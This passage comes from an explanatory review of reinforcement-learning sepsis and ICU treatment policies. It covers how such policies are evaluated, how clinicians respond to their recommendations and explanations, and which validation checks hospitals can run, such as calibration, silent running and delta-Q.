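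Ji and colleagues applied both rules to their own reconstruction of the AI Clinician. Using the first, they found a woman who was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors had nearly stopped her fluids and vasopressors, but the policy recommended restarting both at larger doses, which risked causing fluid in her lungs. In some simulated stays, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors. Doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and monitor them for a while first.

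The patient records show why the policy made this recommendation. Of the 161 patients in that state who received the usual treatment, a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor, 13 died. Only six patients received the treatment the policy recommended, and all six survived. If the treatment made no difference, there would still be a 60% chance that all six would survive.

The second rule selected a man with advanced lung cancer who died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. He survived all five of his simulated stays, under a policy that gave little fluid or vasopressor. The model had no information about his tumour, which the treatment could not have removed.

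Two patients are too few to show how common such errors are, so Ji and colleagues looked for them in the whole dataset. They examined the 100 states in which doctors had least often chosen the recommended action. Doctors had chosen that action about six times per state on average. In 99 of these states, the doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87. These states accounted for about a quarter of all recorded transitions.

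Simulated patients also left intensive care on vasopressors far too often. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was on the drug at the end of 52.8% of simulated stays, compared with 4.9% of real ones. The four-hour windows may be part of the reason, because a patient who received the drug only at the start of the last window counts as being on it at discharge.

Another cause was the cut-off after 20 time steps. The researchers who prepared the data had attached each patient's 90-day outcome to the last recorded step, so patients still in intensive care at the cut-off seemed to leave then. The model does not record how long a patient has stayed, and it spread these false departures over earlier steps, so too many simulated stays under the doctors' own policy were short. Komorowski and colleagues' simulated mortality matched the real figure almost exactly, but average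 mortality can match even when simulated patients leave at the wrong time.

Trajectory inspection depends on the judgement of reviewers who know how the real patient fared. They may dismiss a correct recommendation because it is surprising. The cases are deliberately extreme, which helps reviewers find faults but makes the cases unsuitable for estimating the policy's average performance.

### Checking stated properties with COOL-MC

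A clinician may want to know how often a policy would withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) answers such questions by calculation instead of sampling, using COOL-MC, a tool built on a model checker. A model checker is a program that computes the exact probability of a stated event in a mathematical model.

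The tool starts with the states in which patients arrive and looks up the policy's treatment for each. It adds every state that could follow, then repeats the process until it finds no new ones. Because the policy fixes the treatment in each state, only chance determines which state comes next, and the model checker can add up the probabilities of all the paths that meet a condition. For severe patients in the invented hospital, this gives the same 0.72 as before.

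COOL-MC also labels the states in clinical terms. Gross used the ICU-Sepsis simulator and labelled a state "high SOFA" if its score was in the top quarter. These are some of the results:

| Event | Policy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Best possible | 0.875 |
| Survival | Worst possible | 0.633 |
| High SOFA at some point | Whichever policy makes this least likely | 0.443 |
| Survival | Learned | 0.875 |
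| Survival with no fluids or vasopressors at any step | Learned | 0.216 |
| Maximum fluids without vasopressors at some point | Learned | 0.541 |
| Maximum fluids and vasopressors at some point | Learned | 0.103 |

The learned policy's survival matches the best possible, as expected from its training. Gross first trained the network to copy the optimal policy, then trained it further with a safeguard that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one.

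Gross removed each measurement from the policy network's inputs in turn and recalculated survival. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival the most, and that input ranked first by permutation importance in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

That conclusion needs some care, because a policy that achieves the best possible survival must be choosing an optimal treatment, by the simulator's standards, in every state it reaches. The network only had to tell apart 716 fixed patient descriptions, and it may use the previous dose to recognise them. This becomes dangerous with real patients, whose earlier dose and present condition can combine in ways that the 716 descriptions do not include. For example, if a doctor gave too much fluid in the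 last window, the policy might continue the mistake.

The probabilities are exact for the simulator, but their accuracy for patients depends on how well the simulator represents them. The results are limited by the simulator's coarse patient groups and old records. Its safeguard against rare treatments is also a limitation, because if a policy recommended a dose that hardly any doctor had tried, COOL-MC would report the survival that follows ordinary doses. COOL-MC also requires a fixed list of doses and a policy that depends only on the current state.

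### A faithful explanation of a wrong value

Suppose that a hospital's policy gives a vasopressor to the 800 patients whose lactate is below 4 mmol/L and withholds it from the 200 whose lactate is higher. Some of those 200 are in shock. Others have recently had a seizure, which can raise lactate for a short time, and the recorded state doesn't include seizures. These invented figures show how many of the 200 survived:

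| Patients with high lactate | Given a vasopressor | Not given one |
|---|---|---|
| In shock | 45 of 90 | 6 of 30 |
| Recent seizure | 9 of 10 | 63 of 70 |
| All | 54 of 100 | 69 of 100 |

The model uses only the last row, so it estimates a value of 0.54 with a vasopressor and 0.69 without one. In fact, if none of the 200 patients received the drug, 48% would survive (20% of those in shock and 90% of the others). If all of them received it, 66% would survive.

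A decision tree with one branch, on lactate, describes this policy with a fidelity of 1. Shapley values are just as accurate. The policy recommends a vasopressor for 80% of all patients but for none with high lactate, so for a patient with high lactate, lactate has a Shapley value of −0.80 and every other measurement has a value of zero. Both explanations are faithful to the policy, but following it would still lead to more deaths, since 61.5% of the 200 patients with high lactate survived under their doctors' own treatment.

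A model checker would return a survival probability of exactly 0.69 for these patients, because it uses the same counts. Influence analysis would flag nothing, because the error is spread over all 100 untreated patients and removing any one of them changes the probability by at most 0.007, or about 1%.

Trajectory inspection could also miss the fault. Withholding a drug is not aggressive treatment, and a predicted survival of 69% is only 7.5 percentage points above the observed rate, so neither selection rule would necessarily pick out this group. If reviewers did examine the group, they would have a good chance of finding the cause from the medical notes.

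The one-branch tree is the most likely to alert a doctor to a problem, because the doctor will want to know why patients with high lactate should go without a vasopressor. The tree doesn't contain the reason, but the doctor can use it to find which patients' notes to read. The notes would show that 70 of the 100 untreated patients had recently had a seizure. Once developers add seizures to the state, the value for patients without a recent seizure is 0.50 with a vasopressor and 0.20 without one, so the policy now recommends a vasopressor for them.

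## How clinicians respond to recommendations and explanations

In the seizure example, a doctor could find the fault using the decision tree only if its advice seemed odd and the doctor then read the notes. Developers often assume that explanations help clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice. Several research teams have tested this by giving clinicians recommendations and recording what they do.

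Studies of how clinicians respond to recommendations are easy to misread because they measure different things. Stated trust is how much clinicians say they trust a system, usually on a rating scale. Acceptance is how often they follow its advice. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. A doctor who followed every recommendation would have a perfect acceptance rate but would also give any dangerous dose the system suggested. Appropriate reliance matters most to patients, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody knows the best dose for most patients with sepsis.

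### What clinicians say they want

Stacy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, surveyed 33 clinicians, most of them residents, about an app called QRhythm. It recommends treatment for atrial fibrillation, either by slowing the heart rate or by restoring a normal rhythm in one of three ways. The clinicians rated the importance of five features from 1 to 5:

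| Feature | Average importance |
|---|---|
| The app recommends nothing unsafe | 4.7 |
| It uses information that makes clinical sense | 4.5 |
| Its data come from a population like the clinician's own patients | 4.3 |
| The clinician can understand its reasoning | 4.3 |
| The clinician can disagree with it | 3.85 |

The list did not include evidence that patients do better when doctors use the app, so the survey did not measure how much clinicians care about such evidence. Only six of the 33 had used the app with real patients. Three of them somewhat agreed that they trusted its recommendations, two were neutral and one somewhat disagreed. The app had barely begun to learn from outcomes, because its developers had first trained it on 100 patients to predict which treatment a clinician would choose.

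In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors rated from 1 to 5 how important different kinds of evidence were to their use of an AI system. Randomised trials averaged 3.33 and observational studies 3.01, a surprisingly small difference given how much more a trial can establish.

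### How advice changes prescriptions

The same doctors also took part in an experiment. Each prescribed hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients described on a computer screen. For some patients they had no extra information. For others they saw the doses that other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a list of the measurements that had most influenced it. The table gives the average difference from the doses that doctors prescribed for the same patients without extra information:

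| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI recommendations had a statistically significant effect on the doses of both drugs, but the other doctors' doses did not. Adding an explanation made no appreciable difference. These figures count increases and decreases alike, so part of each one reflects ordinary variation between doctors. They also do not measure whether the new doses were better.

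Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors. Doctors' general attitudes to AI were not significantly related to how closely they followed the advice either. A hospital that surveys its staff before introducing a system may therefore learn little about how they will use it.

The explanations may have had so little effect for several reasons. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The recommendation alone may also have influenced doctors as much as any advice could, or they may have stopped reading the explanations because they had to make 16 decisions in a row.

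Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than they would usually give, but varied more when it was higher. Presumably some doctors followed the higher recommendation while others kept to their usual dose.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians in an American hospital system to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four real cases. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 18,143 patients in MIMIC-IV and chose cases in which its advice differed from what doctors most often did for similar patients. For both fluids and the vasopressor, the clinicians decided whether to start or increase treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

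The clinicians treated the first patient without AI advice. For the second, they saw a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of the measurements that had placed the patient in a particular state. For the last, they saw the recommendation with a bar chart of five possible treatments, showing the model's value score for each treatment and how often doctors had used it.

The clinicians made the recommended choice for both drugs in about 42% of cases, whichever form the advice took, and in 33% of cases when they saw no advice. They made only 24 decisions without advice, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On a seven-point scale, they rated the advice an average of 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than as a written recommendation alone, but they were no more likely to follow it. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity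 with the system may explain some of the higher ratings.

The average acceptance rate hid large differences between clinicians:

| Group | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They often accepted some parts and rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted or rejected it as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

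Seniority did not explain which group each clinician was in, and both clinicians in the Trust group were attending physicians, the most senior grade. Those who negotiated might accept the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or change the dose. One agreed with a recommendation to give both but would have started with fluids and added the vasopressor only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. The clinicians who negotiated rated the advice as more useful than the others did (4.6 compared with 2.8).

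Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of these behaviours to appropriate reliance, because it let clinicians use what they knew about the patient. But a clinician who accepts half the advice and delays the rest follows a different policy, so the learned policy's value estimate no longer applies.

Clinicians often rejected advice because of how developers had simplified the treatment problem. One recommendation was for 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which a clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Several were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours and would have checked the response after one or two. Eleven said they would gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. The model had no access to such tests, so these clinicians had good reason to trust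 their own judgement over its advice.

### Whether doctors stop dangerous advice

Neither experiment had advice labelled as good or bad, so neither could measure appropriate reliance. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) addressed this by making up the recommendations, some safe and some unsafe. They had 38 intensive care physicians each treat six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The advice was safe for four of the patients, and for the other two it recommended extreme overdoses or underdoses.

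The physicians chose their doses, saw the advice with four kinds of explanation, and then confirmed or changed their doses. They also said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the recommended doses automatically. These are the approximate numbers implied by the reported percentages:

| Advice | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (76 cases) | 63 (83%) | 13 (17%) |
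| Safe (152 cases) | 44 (29%) | 108 (71%) |

The physicians clearly distinguished between the two kinds of advice, but they missed about one in six dangerous recommendations. The 92% rejection rate in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. That is a generous count, because physicians had asked for one in 40% of cases before seeing any advice.

Suppose a system gives unsafe advice once in every hundred recommendations and doctors respond as they did in the simulation. Of 10,000 recommendations, they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones. A doctor may be right to stop safe advice because they have a better plan, but a policy that improves on usual care would lose much of its benefit if doctors stopped its safe advice this often. Doctors might also become less watchful if unsafe advice were that rare.

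Doctors can also reject advice and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this with a simple ratio:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

Influence is how far a doctor moves from the planned dose towards the recommended one, as a fraction of the gap between them. For example, if a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and prescribes 0.20, the influence is 0.25. The average influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but the same influence changes the dose much more when the recommendation is extreme. On average, vasopressor doses changed by 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice.

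Colleagues also had some influence. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had blocked the recommendation then agreed to let it go ahead.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking glasses on 19 of the physicians to test whether explanations helped them recognise unsafe advice. The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

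The design also limited how much the explanations could help, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The experiment therefore can't show whether a better explanation would have revealed the danger. As in the 2023 experiment, physicians' ratings did not match their behaviour, since those who called an explanation useful did not look at it more often. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, similarly argues that trust ratings and adoption rates don't show whether users went back to check the original evidence.

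The 2025 results come from the same simulation as the eye-tracking study, so they do not independently confirm it. Some separate evidence comes from a psychiatry study, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, in which clinicians received correct advice, incorrect advice or none when choosing antidepressants for written cases. Five specialists had decided which drugs were good and poor choices. According to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations did not stop the poor advice from misleading clinicians.

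Extreme doses are probably the easiest errors to notice. When the simulation's designers tested the cases on other doctors, 93% of their judgements agreed with the safe and unsafe labels. A real policy is more likely to recommend something plausible but wrong, such as withholding vasopressors from a patient who seems only moderately ill. Other doctors have done much worse with less obvious errors. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem.

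### Safety limits for the AI Clinician

Since doctors do not stop every dangerous recommendation, developers also try to make such recommendations less common. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, worked with expert clinicians to define four hazards for the AI Clinician. They then counted how often doctors had taken the hazardous decision when a patient was in the relevant condition:

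| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors took it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Highest fluid dose | 37% |

The original AI Clinician chose hazardous treatments slightly less often than doctors did. The team then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each such decision:

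| Policy | Hazardous decisions out of 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors, but it still made nearly 19,000. A penalty discourages a treatment without forbidding it, so clinicians can't assume that a policy trained this way will never recommend a penalized treatment.

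Festor and colleagues say that the penalty did not substantially reduce the policy's performance, but the value estimates behind this claim are hard to believe. The estimates are 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. On the original AI Clinician's scale, without discounting, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and 0 would mean that half of them died. In the original study, about 78% of patients survived.

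The team also did not test whether the hazardous decisions harmed patients, and some of these decisions were probably deliberate. Doctors may tolerate low blood pressure in an otherwise well patient, or raise it above normal after a brain haemorrhage. Some patients may have been receiving end-of-life care despite efforts to exclude them. The hazards are still useful as warnings that clinicians can understand and dispute, and they address the concern that ranked highest in the atrial fibrillation survey. But the study did not measure whether clinicians relied on the system more appropriately once it had these limits.

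### Delphi's written justifications

Delphi, the system by Tao and colleagues, combines a value network with explicit treatment rules. One rule might recommend a medium vasopressor dose for a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate. If the patient fits the blood pressure condition with a score of 0.9 and the lactate condition with a score of 0.7, and the rule has a confidence of 0.8, its support for that dose is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. Delphi weighs this support against the network's Q values to choose the treatment.

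A language model then writes a justification. It receives the patient's measurements, a graph of how they may affect one another, the Q values, the rules that applied and any relevant guidelines. Even with this information, it could emphasise a reason that had little effect on the recommendation.

Eight intensive care physicians rated Delphi's decisions and the doctors' original decisions for 50 patients with sepsis, without being told which was which. Apart from adoption, the ratings used a seven-point scale:

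| Measure | Delphi | Original doctors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would adopt | 83.75% | 78.00% | 5.75 percentage points |
| Trust | 5.20 | 4.78 | 0.42 points (8.8%) |
| Safety | 5.01 | 4.54 | 0.47 points (10.4%) |
| Understandability | 5.40 | 4.96 | 0.44 points (8.9%) |

The 10.4% for safety is a relative increase in an average rating, not a 10.4% reduction in the number of patients harmed. The differences are modest, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. The physicians would also have rejected 22% of their colleagues' decisions, so they could often disagree even with a policy that copied experienced doctors perfectly.

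The blinding may not have worked well. Physicians spent an average of 12.1 seconds on each Delphi decision and 4.2 seconds on each original one. Tao and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of reflection, but physicians may have needed it just to read a justification. If only Delphi's decisions came with one, physicians could have guessed which decisions were Delphi's, and the ratings would partly measure how well the language model wrote.

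In a separate comparison, Delphi with explanations scored 4.6 for trust, while a reinforcement learning system without them scored 4.3. The two systems also recommended treatments in different ways, so again the explanations may not have caused the difference. When physicians rejected Delphi's advice, their most common reason was that it left out important factors (30%), followed by advice that seemed too simple (25%) and unclear explanations (20%).

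No patient received Delphi's treatments, so the ratings cannot show whether it would save lives. Physicians judge a decision by what they know and can see, including whether it follows the guidelines. In the seizure example, a policy that led to more deaths might have received high ratings for trust and safety because its justification was fluent.

### Outcome evidence, explanations and usual practice

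Of the three, agreement with usual practice is most closely linked to acceptance. In two of Sivaraman and colleagues' four cases, the AI's advice matched what most attending physicians chose without it. Clinicians fully followed the advice in about 30 of 72 decisions, and about 24 of those 30 were in these two cases.

This does not show that agreement makes clinicians rely on a system, because many would have made the same choice without advice, and the experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations. But departures from usual practice did damage trust. Eight clinicians expected the system to follow the sepsis guidelines, and one said that he was "rapidly losing faith" when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure he did not consider low. A learned policy that tries to improve on usual care therefore risks losing clinicians' trust.

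Clinicians may be more open to advice where guidelines leave room for judgement. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians discussed a sepsis case. They saw little use for AI in routine steps such as the first dose of fluid, but were more receptive to help with later fluids and the choice of vasopressor, often only if they trusted the data. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from five people.

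Explanations improved clinicians' ratings in some of these studies, but in the experiments on sepsis treatment they did not clearly increase acceptance of recommendations or rejection of bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared explanations with information about the system's accuracy, but for diagnosis rather than treatment. Participants recommended a follow-up test in 51% of negative cases when they saw which features contributed to the prediction, in 45% when they saw the system's performance figures, and in 40% when they saw similar examples. The differences were not statistically significant.

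Clinicians' comments suggest that evidence about outcomes could matter most. Several clinicians interviewed by Sivaraman and colleagues would decide whether to trust the system based on its validation study, before seeing any recommendations. Some wanted a randomised trial, while others would have accepted a link between following the advice and better outcomes, even though differences in illness severity could confound it.

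However, none of the treatment experiments gave such evidence to some clinicians and withheld it from others, so its effect on reliance is unknown. Good evidence is also scarce. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most of the research on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses. A trial could provide better evidence, but it will reveal little about the policy itself if clinicians ignore or only partly follow the advice.

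None of these studies showed clinicians whether the value estimates were calibrated. The physicians in the simulated ward saw differences in Q values and predicted changes in mortality, but the researchers had made up the AI system. Sivaraman and colleagues displayed real value scores without showing how closely they had matched patients' outcomes. One clinician in the Trust group asked, "This higher score means that they had better outcomes?" and decided to follow it, although the score was only the model's prediction.

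## Checks that a hospital can run before and during use

Clinicians cannot tell from a value score whether it matches what happened to patients, so the hospital has to check this before showing them the score. Most of the checks use records and staff that a large hospital already has. The table lists them roughly in the order a hospital would run them. The times are estimates for a hospital that treats 400 eligible sepsis patients a year.

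| Check | Data needed | Time to an answer | Who can do it | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of values | Value estimates and the reward formula | Hours | Analyst | Repair the value model |
| Coverage | Recent local treatment records | Weeks | Analyst and intensive care doctor | Switch off advice where records are thin |
| Local calibration | Outcomes of several hundred local patients | Weeks | Statistician | Recalibrate, or hide the scores for the affected group |
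| Other datasets and rewards | Records from another hospital | Months | Developer and statistician | Return to training |
| Silent running | Live patient data | Weeks for data faults, a year for outcomes | IT staff, analyst and doctors | Correct the fault and start again |
| Similar patients and model disagreement | Past records and several fitted models | Seconds | Software | Withhold the recommendation |
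| Delta-Q | Value estimates for both treatments | Seconds | Software and treating clinician | Look at the patient again |
| Randomised trial | Outcomes of thousands of patients | Years, in several hospitals | Trial unit | Do not adopt the policy |
| Outcomes in routine use | Predictions and outcomes for every patient | Three months for a large error, years for a small one | Hospital quality team | Pause the system and review cases |

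### Testing the policy on the hospital's own records

An analyst can check in an afternoon whether any value estimates lie outside the range of possible returns. If any do, the developers need to repair the value model before anyone starts the slower checks.

For the coverage check, the analyst runs the policy on recent local records and counts how often doctors gave the recommended treatment to similar patients, with a separate count for each level of severity. Suppose doctors gave the recommended dose in 30% of decisions for moderately ill patients but in only 1% for patients in severe shock. If nine in ten decisions concern moderately ill patients and the rest concern patients in severe shock, the overall figure is about 27%, which looks adequate. The hospital could let the policy advise on moderately ill patients and switch it off for patients in severe shock.

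Local calibration needs outcomes as well as treatments. The hospital should test the values for the clinicians' policy, because its own doctors' treatment produced the outcomes, and again separate the patients by severity. These invented figures are for 600 local patients:

| Patients | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 450 less ill | 54 (12%) | 36 (8%) |
| 150 severely ill | 36 (24%) | 54 (36%) |
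| All 600 | 90 (15%) | 90 (15%) |

The overall prediction is exactly right, but the model predicts too many deaths among less ill patients and far too few among the severely ill. Chance would rarely move mortality in the severe group by more than 7 percentage points, so the 12-point gap suggests a real fault. The hospital could recalibrate the values on local data, or hide them for severely ill patients until the developers correct them.

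A policy should also work on records from more than one hospital. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* for RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. They built and tested it with the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. The part of the system that predicts a patient's blood glucose over the next day had an average error of 2.13 mmol/L on the internal test set and 2.28 mmol/L on the external one.

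The small increase suggests that the model had learned more than one hospital's habits, although all the patients came from the same city. The average error is still large, at more than a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L).

### Changing the reward used for evaluation

How good a policy looks can depend on how its developers balanced goals in the reward. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, examined this with ventilator policies for patients with severe COVID-19. They used 1,118 admissions from a Dutch intensive care database, divided into one-hour steps. The policies chose the oxygen concentration and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out (PEEP). An interim reward covered blood oxygen and the removal of carbon dioxide, and a final reward covered death, length of stay and where the patient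 went after discharge.

Nobody knows the right balance between the two rewards, so Roggeveen and colleagues trained models with six different weightings, from 0.25 to 8. They then scored each policy with the five weightings it had not trained on, a procedure they call cross off-policy evaluation. It eliminated many candidates:

1. They trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each, one of them with restricted choices.
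2. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in the initial evaluation.
3. Of the 17,182, only 9,635 (56%) also did well under the other weightings.
4. They selected the best 100 models for closer clinical inspection.

A hospital that tested only one reward could therefore have chosen any of 7,547 policies whose apparent success depended on that reward.

A harmful policy can still pass all six tests. Suppose that a policy scores 20 points higher than the doctors on oxygenation and 4 points lower on survival, and that the weight multiplies the oxygenation points. At the lowest weight, 0.25, the policy is ahead by 5 − 4 = 1 point, and its lead grows as the weight increases. It passes every test even though more patients die. Hospitals should therefore ask for separate results on each part of the reward. These results would be meaningful because Roggeveen and colleagues require each part to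 reflect a desirable outcome by itself.

Cross-evaluation also reuses the same patients. The scores came from the 30% of admissions kept for testing, about 335 stays. With so many policies compared, some would score well by luck, so the selected policies need a further test on patients not used to select them. Changing the weights also does not remove confounding by severity.

Roggeveen and colleagues inspected their models and found a problem that the scores had not revealed. One model was in the top tenth and had positive results under every weighting, but it gave unusually low values to one combination, a PEEP of 10–14 cmH₂O with 80–100% oxygen. Although its recommendations looked clinically reasonable, the researchers thought this bias could rule it out for clinical use.

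### Limiting how far a recommendation can move

The restricted policies in the Dutch study could recommend only settings close to the patient's current ones. PEEP and oxygen could each stay at the current level or move by one level, so a PEEP of 6–10 could rise to 10–14 but not directly to more than 14. The policies could recommend stopping ventilation only from certain settings. If the patient was not on a ventilator, they could recommend any action.

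Limiting each change to a neighbouring setting prevents abrupt changes, which can harm an unstable patient. It does not guarantee coverage, because doctors may rarely have used the neighbouring setting for similar patients. The limit also applies to each step separately. With four PEEP levels and one-hour steps, a patient could go from the lowest level to the highest in three hours if doctors followed every recommendation.

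A hospital that wants to keep to familiar treatments needs an additional rule, such as a minimum number of similar patients who received the recommended setting. It should also tell clinicians about the restriction, because a patient who suddenly deteriorates may need a large change that the policy cannot recommend.

### Running the system silently

In silent running, the software reads live data and stores a recommendation for each patient without showing it to the treating staff. Patients receive the care they would have received anyway, so the hospital can test the system under working conditions with little risk.

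Silent running shows whether the live data match the records used in training. For instance, a database may list a blood test under the time a nurse took the sample, although the result reached the ward an hour later. A retrospective test could then give the policy the result an hour before the live system would have it. Within weeks, analysts can find late results, missing measurements and doses in the wrong units. They can also count recommendations that break the hospital's safety limits, and ask an intensive care doctor to review the most surprising recommendations while the cases are recent.

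The hospital can then repeat the coverage and calibration checks on current patients. The calibration check takes longer because enough outcomes have to accumulate. Silent running cannot show the effect of the advice, since nobody follows it, or whether clinicians will reject the dangerous recommendations.

As a cautious next step, a hospital can show the advice to specialists who remain free to ignore it. Wang and colleagues did this after installing RL-DITR in a hospital's information system. Endocrinologists reviewed its insulin plans for 20 patients at the bedside, then reviewed them again at least two weeks later. They adopted 77.5% of the plans at the second review, more than at the first. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust, but it does not show that the doses were better. Specialists may also accept advice more readily because they are used to it.

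### Counting similar patients and comparing models

Once clinicians can see the recommendations, software can check each one in seconds by searching the records for similar patients who received the recommended treatment. If only 4 of the 200 most similar patients received it, the value estimate depends on those few patients or on extrapolation. The hospital might withhold any recommendation with fewer than 20 such patients. Even 20 give only a rough estimate, because at 80% survival the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

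Distance is another way to measure coverage. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, combines a patient's condition and treatment into a single point, then calculates its average distance from the ten nearest points in the records. During training, the method lowers the reward for isolated points but does not penalise the least isolated 30%. A hospital could treat a large distance as a warning. But a nearly identical patient who received a different dose may still be a close neighbour, so a count of patients who received the recommended dose is easier to interpret.

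The software can also compare several models, each trained on a different random sample of patients. Suppose five models estimate survival for two patients under a low and a high dose. For the first patient, all ten estimates lie between 79% and 83%, so the choice of dose makes little difference under any of the models, even if they rank the doses differently. For the second patient, the estimates range from 50% to 85%. The records cannot support a choice between the doses for this patient, so the system should withhold its advice and suggest a senior opinion.

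Models often disagree when treatments work equally well. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with simulated patients, whose best treatments were known. Algorithms trained on the same data recommended different treatments for the same patient.

In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed an app that sets pelvic floor exercises for men with incontinence after prostate surgery. A clinician reviews the suggested plan if the model's confidence is low or the patient has complex coexisting illnesses.

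Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because hidden selection in the records can mislead all of them in the same way.

### What delta-Q can and cannot show

Delta-Q compares the recommended treatment with the one the clinician chose:

ΔQ = Q(s, recommended action) − Q(s, clinician's action)

Roggeveen and colleagues introduced delta-Q as a new measure and suggested that a positive value might mean that the model's choice would lead to a better outcome. But most learned policies recommend the action with the highest Q in the model, so their delta-Q can't be negative, however good the clinician's decision is. It is zero if the clinician makes the same choice as the model or one with an equal Q, and positive otherwise.

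Even a model that had learned nothing would produce positive delta-Q values. If it gave each of 25 actions a random value between 0 and 1, the highest value would average about 0.96 and the value of the clinician's action would average 0.50, so delta-Q would average about 0.46.

A well-fitted model can be misleading in the same way. In the invented hospital from the earlier sections, the learned policy's values for severe patients are 0.72 for a vasopressor and 0.54 for fluids, so delta-Q is 0.18 when a doctor gives fluids. It would be the same if the drug had no effect and the difference arose only because doctors had given it to stronger patients.

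Delta-Q can be negative if the policy does not choose the highest Q, as with the restricted ventilator policy. If the best setting it may recommend has a value of 0.70 and the clinician makes a larger change with a value of 0.76, delta-Q is −0.06. Roggeveen and colleagues point out that a clinician's decision can therefore be better than the restricted policy's.

Wanjari averages the same difference over sepsis decisions and reports it as a measure of policy quality. The average was −0.0169 for implicit Q-learning and 0.0138 for the new method, Geo-IQL. It can be negative because these algorithms use a separate network to choose actions. Wanjari interprets a positive, rising value as a sign that the algorithm makes better decisions than clinicians on average, but the figures do not support that conclusion because each model scores its own choices. The two figures are also hard to compare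 because Geo-IQL trains on rewards lowered by its distance penalty.

Developers can make delta-Q more informative by training two models on separate groups of patients, then choosing the treatment with one and calculating delta-Q with the other. Double Q-learning uses the same idea to reduce overestimation. If the values were random, the average delta-Q would then be zero instead of 0.46. Using a second model would remove much of the error due to chance, but not errors that both groups of records share.

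Roggeveen and colleagues also mapped average delta-Q across the ventilator settings that doctors had chosen. This gap was small at a PEEP above 14 with 80–100% oxygen. It was larger at a PEEP below 10 and at oxygen concentrations below 60%, which they identified as the areas most in need of improvement.

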